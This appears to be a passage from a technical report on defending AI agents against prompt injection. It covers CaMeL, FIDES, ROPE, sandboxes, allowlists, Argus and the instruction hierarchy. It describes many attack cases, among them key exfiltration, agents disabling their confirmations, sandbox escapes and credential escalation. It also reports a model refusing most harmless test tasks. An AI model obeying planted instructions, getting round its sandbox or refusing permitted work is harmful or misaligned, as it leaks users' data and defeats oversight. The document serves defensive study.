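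In plan-then-execute, as in Meijer's proposal, the model lists all its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. The harness then refuses any call that isn't on the list. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can still change the body of the email, which the model writes after reading the calendar.

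A plan that fixes only the tools gives much less protection. Suppose a file assistant commits to using only `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could still make it use these two commands to find confidential files and put them on a public network drive.

How much an agent loses by planning ahead depends on its job. An email and calendar assistant should lose little, because a stranger's email should rarely decide what the assistant does. A database agent loses more, because if the model can't see its query results, it can't check them against the question or refine the query.

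Planning ahead also doesn't help if the hostile text is in the user's own request, perhaps because the user pasted it from a website. In some applications, the harness can delete the request as soon as the model has turned it into a database query, a design called context minimisation. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote, the model then writes its reply without the customer's message, so the message can't also be used to get a discount.

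When an agent has to read many documents, it can give each one to a separate model that has no tools. If the task is to collect a month's invoices, for example, each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. The agent then sends the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect what happens to the other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design map-reduce, after a method for splitting large computations among many machines.

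### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Map-reduce is a special case of the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them.

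If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model first requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to display `$VAR2` to the user. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools.

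The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model if the controller can check that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories. Anything longer could carry a new injection.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single mistake in the controller could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. A manipulated summary could also persuade the user to do what the attacker wants, for example by pasting a block of scrambled text that contains private data into a website.

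Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. The privileged model can't read the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to whatever address the variable holds. As with `find` and `mv`, the attacker changes one of the plan's arguments but not the plan itself.

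### CaMeL: checking where each value came from

CaMeL, which DeepMind researchers and others presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes this weakness by tracking each value's origin. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against a security policy.

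The example assistant, which can search email, edit a public repository and post to any web address, could work this way. Suppose its developer writes: "Dana emailed me the release notes for version 2. Write an announcement from them and post it to the forum she links to." The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It might write:

```python
email = search_email("release notes version 2")
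text  = quarantined_model("Write an announcement from this", email)
forum = quarantined_model("Find the forum's web address", email)
post_to_web(address=forum, body=text)
```

The policy always allows `search_email`. It allows `post_to_web` only if the address is trusted, meaning it came from the developer's request or from a list the developer approved.

Suppose an attacker has sent an email with the same subject line, and the search returns it instead of Dana's. The email contains hidden instructions for any AI model that reads it to look for password-reset links in the mailbox and post them to the attacker's website. This might work on an ordinary agent, but here the program has no step that searches for password-reset links, and the quarantined model can't add one or call a tool itself.

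The quarantined model may still return the attacker's website as the value of `forum`. The interpreter records that this value came from an email, so it blocks the post or prompts the developer to approve the address. It would do the same with a genuine link from Dana, because the policy depends only on where the address came from.

If the developer had typed the forum's address into the request, the post would go ahead, and the attacker would control its text. The announcement could include a fake security warning or a link to a malicious download, published in the developer's name. The policy could require `text` to be trusted too, but then the assistant could never post anything based on an email. A developer who reads the draft before it is posted might catch the forgery.

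The attacker can also steal anything that the program gives the quarantined model along with the hostile email. If the program had passed it the ten latest emails, the hostile one could have made the model copy private text from the other nine into the announcement. The policy could prevent this by letting text from an email go only to people who may read that email. But this rule would also stop the assistant from posting Dana's notes to a public forum unless the developer approved the post.

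CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's request contains no hostile text, that the tools are trustworthy and that the policies are right. Willison worries most about the policies. Somebody has to write them and keep them up to date, and he finds access rules hard to get right even after two decades in application security. If the policies are too strict, the assistant asks for approval so often that users stop reading the questions.

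### Information flow control and FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information flow control, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies the same theory more directly. It gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label is either public or secret, or a list of the people who may read the data.

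If an agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔, called the join, combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. Joining T and U gives U, so anything that depends partly on untrusted data is untrusted. For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

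Two rules then decide whether a tool call may go ahead:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any argument that the policy protects, such as a recipient, depend only on trusted data.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people who may read the data.

The second rule doesn't stop an injection by itself, since an attacker could still make the agent send a message. But only people who already had permission to read the message's contents could see them.

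A model's output can depend on anything in its context window, so the safe choice is to give the output the combined label of everything there. In a simple agent, one untrusted email then blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables, as in the Dual LLM pattern. It hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive, so the main model can still see, for example, a trusted date next to an untrusted subject line.

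FIDES is also more flexible than CaMeL, whose privileged model has to write the whole program in advance. In FIDES, the main model chooses one step at a time and can open a hidden variable. Opening it makes the context untrusted, so any consequential action after that would break the first rule.

Some tasks need only a little information from the hidden text. For example, a user may ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to the calendar if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns yes or no. The main model receives only that result. If the result is yes, the main model calls the quarantined model again to extract the meeting's details into another hidden variable, which the harness passes to the calendar tool.

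The emails therefore contribute only one bit of information to the choice of action. FIDES records this in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar and choose its details, but can't turn the request into a bank transfer.

FIDES assumes that the user, the main model's instructions, the tool descriptions and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has labelled the data correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A forgotten label could therefore let an attacker's text through.

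FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct copying of data. Suppose an agent visits one website if a confidential file mentions redundancies and a different website if it doesn't. Anyone who sees which site the agent visits learns whether the file mentions redundancies, even though the agent never sent any of its text. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect leaks, because doing so would bar the agent from almost any publicly visible action after it had read something secret. CaMeL has the same problem, and its designers demonstrated two working leaks against their own system.

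### What isolation costs

The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the main model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
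|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, while none succeeded against either agent with checks. The 21 succeeded because FIDES can open hidden text. A simpler defence, in which before starting the model discards the tools it won't need, let through about as many. A stricter version of FIDES that kept all untrusted text hidden stopped every attack even without checks, but it completed fewer tasks than FIDES did without checks.

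The count of zero successful attacks depends on how the researchers labelled the data and which attacks they counted. They marked every field that an AgentDojo attack uses as untrusted, which a real company couldn't do because it wouldn't know where attacks would come from. AgentDojo's scoring also recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues discounted these, partly because some only changed the wording of a message. Discounting those is consistent with what FIDES promises, but an altered message might still mislead its recipient.

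FIDES fails many tasks by design. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but FIDES can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. This test didn't include the technique of yes-or-no answers, so FIDES might do better with it.

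Other failures happened because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

CaMeL's results look better. According to its designers' figures, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attacks of the kind it covers succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The quarantined model has the easier job, so using a small one may avoid some of the extra expense. It could run on the user's own computer, which would also keep private emails away from the company that runs the larger model.

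*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences of this type have reduced task completions on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but argues that the usual comparison is unfair. The paper defines TCR@k as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. Earlier studies compared the protected agent's TCR@0, which allows no approvals, with the unprotected agent's TCR@∞, which allows any number. In practice, many products ask a person to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions, so its score includes tasks that would need human help, which the protected agent didn't get.

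With information flow control, the agent needs approval only for actions that the policy can't clear. Even a basic version reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without losing any tasks. Kolluri and colleagues then extended FIDES by giving the main model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. The resulting system, PRUDENTIA, completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

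PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten. But if the user overlooks an eleventh instruction in the email, vouching for the email makes that instruction trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would always say yes, so their results don't show how often people would make this mistake.

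### Agents that give orders to other agents

In many systems, one agent now divides up a job and delegates the parts to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

One multi-agent system had a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent. Its task was to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handled this text as untrusted data, and it didn't change their programs. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. The notification agent's privileged model received the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that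 emailed the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of the agents' tools returns untrusted data and the agents are free to pass results to one another.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model can read the message but not the variables. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so agents have to pass everything from the database in the variables, where it keeps its tags.

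To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The table shows the other attack results and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
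|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised AgentDojo as a security test. On the tasks it accepted, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

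Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by about 20 percentage points and prevented no attacks in this test, because none worked on GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model needs no protection. The test used a fixed set of attacks, whereas in a large public competition, people who adapted their attacks to the models found some that worked on every leading model tested. The reason to use isolation with a strong model is therefore to guard against attacks that this test didn't include.

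Most of the lost tasks failed because an agent had to write its program before seeing any data. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents couldn't find data for the requested dates or machine and returned data for a nearby one instead. The coordinator's program was already complete, so it continued with the wrong data.

The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on arguments, so their results show only whether an attacker could add steps to a program. Untrusted data can still determine which of the existing steps run. If a program posts an announcement when an email reports that testing is finished, a false email can trigger the post. CaMeL's interpreter also misses some of these dependencies, so a value can stay tagged as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined whether the program changed it. Multi-CaMeL inherits this fault.

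### Accepting values from a source the user named

In the CaMeL example, the developer had asked the assistant to use Dana's link, but the policy blocked the forum's address even when it really came from her. ROPE (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is a defence designed for requests like this.

Before the agent starts work, a separate model called the router reads the user's request, but no untrusted content. For each sensitive argument of each tool, the router chooses a rule about where the value may come from. Some rules require the value to appear in the request itself, while others also accept values from a source that the request names or from the user's own records, such as past transactions. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads, using evidence such as an email's verified sender. Before any call that changes something or sends data out,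 the software checks that each value covered by a rule appears in text from a source that the rule accepts.

For the developer's request, the router could accept a forum link only if it comes from Dana's verified email address. The assistant could then use the link in her email. The check would reject the link in the attacker's lookalike email, however convincing the text, because that email comes from the attacker's own address.

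This protection works only if the platform identifies senders and other sources correctly, the records stay free of attackers' values, and the list of dangerous tools and arguments is complete. If Dana forwarded an attacker's message, for example, the software might treat a link in it as hers. The check also rejects correct values that the agent worked out itself, because they don't appear in any accepted text.

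Unlike CaMeL, ROPE doesn't fix the plan or hide anything from the agent's model, so untrusted text can still influence which actions the agent attempts and which of several accepted values it uses. Some arguments, such as the wording of an email, may be unrestricted. ROPE's guarantee is therefore narrower than CaMeL's, but it completes more tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents have to change their plans as they learn more. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks, and 49.6% of attacks succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With DRIFT, the next best of the strong defences, it completed 18.3% of tasks. DRIFT checks the agent's actions against a plan inferred from the request.

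In one task, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had linked to in an email and send her a summary. DRIFT guessed Lily's email address from the request and then refused the real one. ROPE accepted both the link and the address because they came from Lily. In another task, a defence against prompt injection called PFI caused a rogue action without any attacker involved. It hid Alice's email address from the main model, so the model made one up and sent the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, to the wrong place.

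CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. This result comes from the designers of a competing defence, who used older models that may be poor at writing CaMeL's programs. The main difficulty, which a better model would not remove, is that these tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

### Attacks aimed at the defence itself

Most of these results come from fixed attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe consider this a serious gap. Other defences, which train the model or filter what it reads, looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. When researchers adapted their attacks to twelve of these defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

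LaunchSafe's researchers therefore tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. The check is ordinary software, but a language model writes the list and can extend it after seeing the results of tool calls. The attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, already approved step.

On a selection of AgentDojo tasks, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

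This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one handwritten attack. The attack was worded politely to deceive the model that writes the list, which probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, though its researchers acknowledge these limits.

Ma and colleagues used a stronger attack, in which a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds to find a version that worked against the running defence. Progent let through more than 12% of these attacks with two of the models tested. The share that got past DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5% with one model, while the share that got past ROPE hardly changed. ROPE's final check doesn't use a language model, so rewording an injection can't make it accept a value that it would otherwise reject.

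Neither team ran its adaptive attacks against CaMeL or FIDES, so confidence that those two systems would withstand them rests mainly on the reasoning behind their design. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing attacks that use only actions the agent already has permission to take. The forged announcement on the developer's forum would be such an attack, and CaMeL's policy would allow it.

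## Limiting credentials, network access and the agent's environment

An agent built on a design such as CaMeL can still take some harmful actions, like posting the forged announcement on the developer's forum. Limiting the credentials, files and network connections available to it reduces the damage it can do.

In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step to read the employee's keys to Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter had nothing suspicious to detect because the instructions came from the user, whose requests CaMeL and FIDES also treat as trusted. The theft would have failed if the agent had been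 unable to read the key file or connect to an unknown address.

### A separate identity with narrow credentials

An agent that runs under its user's account can access everything that account can. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's start-up file contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub. Another agent kept all its credentials in a file that any program on the machine could read.

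The first step is to give the agent its own accounts. The user can then tell from the logs which actions were the agent's, and can cut off its access without losing their own. The example assistant, which reads email, edits a public repository and posts to the web, could have its own mailbox, to which the developer forwards only project mail. A hostile message could then no longer make it leak the developer's private correspondence or password-reset links. With its own forum account, the assistant couldn't post in the developer's name, although it could still publish false news under its own name. Separate accounts take some extra administration, and the assistant can't answer questions about mail it never receives.

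Existing login systems don't fit agents well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these systems assume predictable software and a single identity, either a person or a fixed machine. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and suggests the answer may be a mixture of the two.

The agent's credentials should also be narrow and expire soon. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, gets a token with reduced permissions for each session, and the user's own credentials stay outside its virtual machine. By one account, somebody stole Cline's release credential three weeks before using it, so a token that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Expiry doesn't stop an attack that finishes within the session, as the email attack on Deep Research did. Short-lived permissions are also awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating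 a calendar every day.

Maiti's agents don't hold keys. A credential proxy, a program that runs beside each agent, adds the right key to each request and forwards it. A hijacked agent can still misuse a service through the proxy, but it can't give the key to an attacker. Maiti supports the design mainly by matching its controls to eleven attacks from other research, which is weaker evidence than attacking the agents directly.

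Sharing one credential among many agents removes much of the benefit of limiting credentials. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave many test agents the same login for its package service. Agents exploited a flaw to exchange that login for administrator access.

### Read-only access and caps

Each account should start with read-only permission. If the example assistant can't change the repository, four of its eight dangerous paths disappear, but it can't do much of its job. A compromise is to let it propose changes that only the developer can accept. This blocks malicious code if the developer notices it and the build server never runs unaccepted changes with the release key. It doesn't prevent leaks, because proposals to a public project are public.

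Read-only access alone can't prevent data theft. The assistant's email tool is already read-only, yet all four paths that leak private mail depend on it.

Caps limit how much an agent can spend, send or change. Willison recommends that any cloud keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Maiti's credential proxy also limits the number and size of requests.

A cap reduces the total damage but allows anything below it. The fake licence that a web page tricked agents into buying cost only $3. If the example assistant could publish only one short forum post a day, it couldn't leak a whole mailbox at once, but one post is enough to leak a password-reset link or publish a false security warning. A tight cap also interrupts legitimate work on a busy day.

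### Sandboxed files and processes

A sandbox matters most for agents that run commands. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but change them only in its working folder, and blocks network access by default. The sandbox limits the damage the agent can do, so Claude Code can ask for permission less often. Anthropic measured 84% fewer requests.

Claude Cowork has a stricter sandbox because most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. It runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The virtual machine can access only its settings folder and the folders the user has shared. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. A company's security software also can't monitor activity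 inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to examine logs afterwards.

Sandboxing usually slows an agent only slightly. Maiti used gVisor, a sandbox that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. It added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20% to 40%, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

A sandbox fails if the agent can edit the settings that enforce it. In an attack on GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773), planted text made the agent edit a settings file in the project to turn off requests for confirmation. Settings should therefore be stored where the agent can't write. The harness also shouldn't load a project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the project. Anthropic adopted this rule after three reports of Claude Code running attackers' code before the user had agreed. Shortcuts are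 also a risk, because one inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

The example assistant can't run commands, so a sandbox would block none of its eight paths. If the developer let it run the project's tests, a malicious test written by a stranger could read saved passwords from the developer's computer. Willison reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who got past Claude Code's automatic checks in August 2026, advises keeping home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of an agent's reach.

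### An allowlist of network destinations

A network allowlist allows connections only to approved destinations. Maiti gave each type of agent its own list. Research agents, for example, could reach only Anthropic's model, GitHub and a project management service. Such lists need upkeep because large services often change their network addresses and developers need exceptions for new tools.

If the example assistant could post only to the forum, it could no longer send private mail to an attacker's website. It could still copy the mail into a public post, where anyone could read it, though the developer might notice. The paths through the repository and the false forum posts would also remain.

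An approved destination can be dangerous if it accepts uploads. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on its allowlist. In an attack reported in January 2026, a malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the allowlist let the traffic through because the address was approved. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the session's own token. An agent allowed to reach Telegram, as Maiti's operations agents are, might be tricked in the same way with an attacker's Telegram credentials.

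Anthropic concludes that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there. Google made a more obvious mistake with Antigravity, whose default list of approved domains included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

Data can also leave through another program's connection. Apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that if an agent's reply contains a link with private data in its address, fetching the preview sends the data to the attacker before anyone clicks. The agent's allowlist doesn't apply to the messaging app.

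### How Safe Url checks links

An agent that browses the web can't work from a short list of sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) adds that a link on a trusted site may redirect to an untrusted one, and that people learn to ignore frequent warnings. The company's alternative for ChatGPT, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation.

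OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to anyone's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, software looks for it in those records. If the address is there, somebody published it independently of the conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it isn't, ChatGPT has to either find another way to do the task or show the user what the link would transmit and ask for confirmation. In the email attack on Deep Research, the attacker's web address contained a particular employee's details, so it wouldn't have been in the records.

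Safe Url also covers searches in Deep Research and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Its drawback is that users must confirm more links, including harmless ones that contain something personal, such as the user's city in a car search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also requires confirmation for every link to websites that have opted out of being catalogued by OpenAI.

The check examines each address separately, so an agent can still reveal small amounts of information through its choice of public pages. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, suggests making this harder by preventing an agent from opening the same page twice in a session. In 2023, Rehberger first reported to OpenAI that data could leak through links. The company added an early version of the check that December but left it out of its Mac and iPhone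 apps. He worries that product teams could again forget to use it.

Safe Url doesn't stop injections or cover data sent by other means. It wouldn't protect the example assistant, whose posting tool puts the data in the message instead of the URL. In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests more tightly for people at higher risk. Willison approves of it but thinks it suggests that the default settings don't fully prevent data theft.

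### Enforcing limits in the operating system

An agent's harness may miss what a command does after it starts. But every program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a research system that checks these requests on Linux computers. Argus works with existing agents without changes to their code.

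Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. Argus gives a language model only the text the user typed, and the model lists the files and sites named in the request and what the agent may do with each. The agent can then work freely in the project folder, but Argus pauses any attempt to send data, delete an older file or change files elsewhere.

A planted instruction now tells the agent to upload the user's cloud key. Argus marks the program that reads the key file and any program it passes data to. When a marked program tries to connect to the attacker's site, Argus finds that the user never named the site, so it uses a second language model to judge whether the connection fits the task. If the model is less than 70% confident that it does, Argus kills only the uploading program, and the agent can continue fixing the test. Argus ends the session after ten such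 interventions.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with agents that ran real commands in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. To avoid relying on Argus's own alerts, they looked for traces that a successful attack would leave, such as a particular file.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | False alarms in harmless scenarios |
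|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% figure for GPT-5.1 includes 15 scenarios in which the attacker tried to disable Argus. The other overall figures leave these scenarios out, and without them the GPT-5.1 figure is 44.1%. None of the attempts disabled Argus, which runs outside the agent's reach.

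Argus reduced task completion by an average of only 0.7 percentage points. In the same scenarios with GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% of attacks and completed 98.2% of tasks, while CaMeL stopped 54.8% and completed 77.0%. Argus's designers made this comparison, and one group of attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which neither system is designed to resist.

Argus worked best when an attack caused unusual operating system activity. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack that told the agent to run a malicious command, but 80% of attacks planted in search results still succeeded because their web requests resembled ordinary ones. Argus also did poorly in six scenarios that targeted its connection rules. Half of these attacks succeeded with every model except Opus 4.7, and Argus made no improvement with Sonnet 4.6.

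Argus can't follow an attack from one independent agent to another, or block harm done through permitted actions. If the developer asks the example assistant to edit a file, Argus won't stop it from adding a backdoor to that file. Argus would probably also have allowed the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the pasted prompt named both the key file and the destination. A fixed rule that no agent may read cloud keys would have prevented the theft.

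### When the sandbox itself breaks

A sandbox is software, so it can contain flaws that a capable agent might find. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a specially hardened browser. The model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Experts had set it this task, so the result doesn't show that the model tends to escape sandboxes on its own.

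Before the Hugging Face break-in, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox. A separate network control blocked its first attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then reached it through the package service, which had its own internet access.

In Anthropic's experience, widely used sandboxing software has held up, while the company's own additions have failed, including the allowlist through which Cowork's files leaked. This is a good reason not to build a sandbox from scratch. But OpenAI's package service was a commercial product, so every service an agent can reach needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox.

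Both companies strengthened their isolation after the summer's incidents. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to do so. It now blocks high-risk work from reaching the internet, whether directly or through other services, although some jobs can use a controlled store of saved web pages. It also prevents agents from changing their own network limits, and is isolating or replacing the services that agents share.

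Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its tests relied largely on one layer of defence. The company moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to sensitive systems. It also asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to keep API keys outside it. It asks them to start by having the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access.

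These are the companies' own accounts, and they include no results showing how well the new sandboxes withstand a model like Astra. A smaller organisation can still copy their use of two barriers that don't share software or credentials, so that one flaw doesn't compromise both.

### Reversible operations and backups

If the other limits fail, the lasting harm depends on how much the user can undo. Willison advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from one person's email assistant.

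Cowork lets users share a folder so that an agent can change files but not delete them. The agent could still replace a file's contents with nonsense, so the user also needs backups of earlier versions. These should be under an account that the agent can't use, because otherwise it could delete them along with the originals. Someone also has to test restoring the backups, since they may be incomplete.

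The example assistant's repository keeps a history, so the developer can reverse a malicious change if the assistant can't rewrite that history. People who have already installed the software would still have the backdoor. Waiting a day between accepting a change and releasing it would give the developer time to find the problem, but it would also delay urgent fixes. The developer can delete a false forum post, though some people will already have read it. The developer can also cancel a stolen password or key, but can't make a leaked email private again.

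## Training models to resist injection and filtering what they read

Limits on an agent's credentials, files and connections reduce the harm it can do after someone hijacks it. Developers can also make hijacking less likely by training the model to ignore planted instructions or by filtering what it reads. Most organisations get some of this protection from the company that supplies their model, so they mainly need to judge how far to rely on it.

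### Ranking the sources of instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow the ranking of message roles when instructions conflict, and called it the instruction hierarchy. Text from tools ranks last, below the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from the i-th role, counting from the top. Then

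Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

Agents need a stricter rule for tool results than ignoring instructions that conflict with the user's. If a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to forward it to a stranger, the agent could do both without any conflict. Developers therefore also train models to disregard instructions in tool results that go beyond the user's request. But a model can't disregard every instruction in a tool result. A coding agent that reads a project's README, for example, often has to follow its installation steps. The model has to judge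 which instructions belong to the task, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do.

Guo and colleagues built a set of training tasks for the hierarchy. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, a gap for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the response. A second model fills the gap with an attack, which it improves by testing drafts on the model in training. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" in every response, so a failure usually means that the model obeyed the wrong instruction. A model could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks state that the password isn't confidential and count a refusal as a failure.

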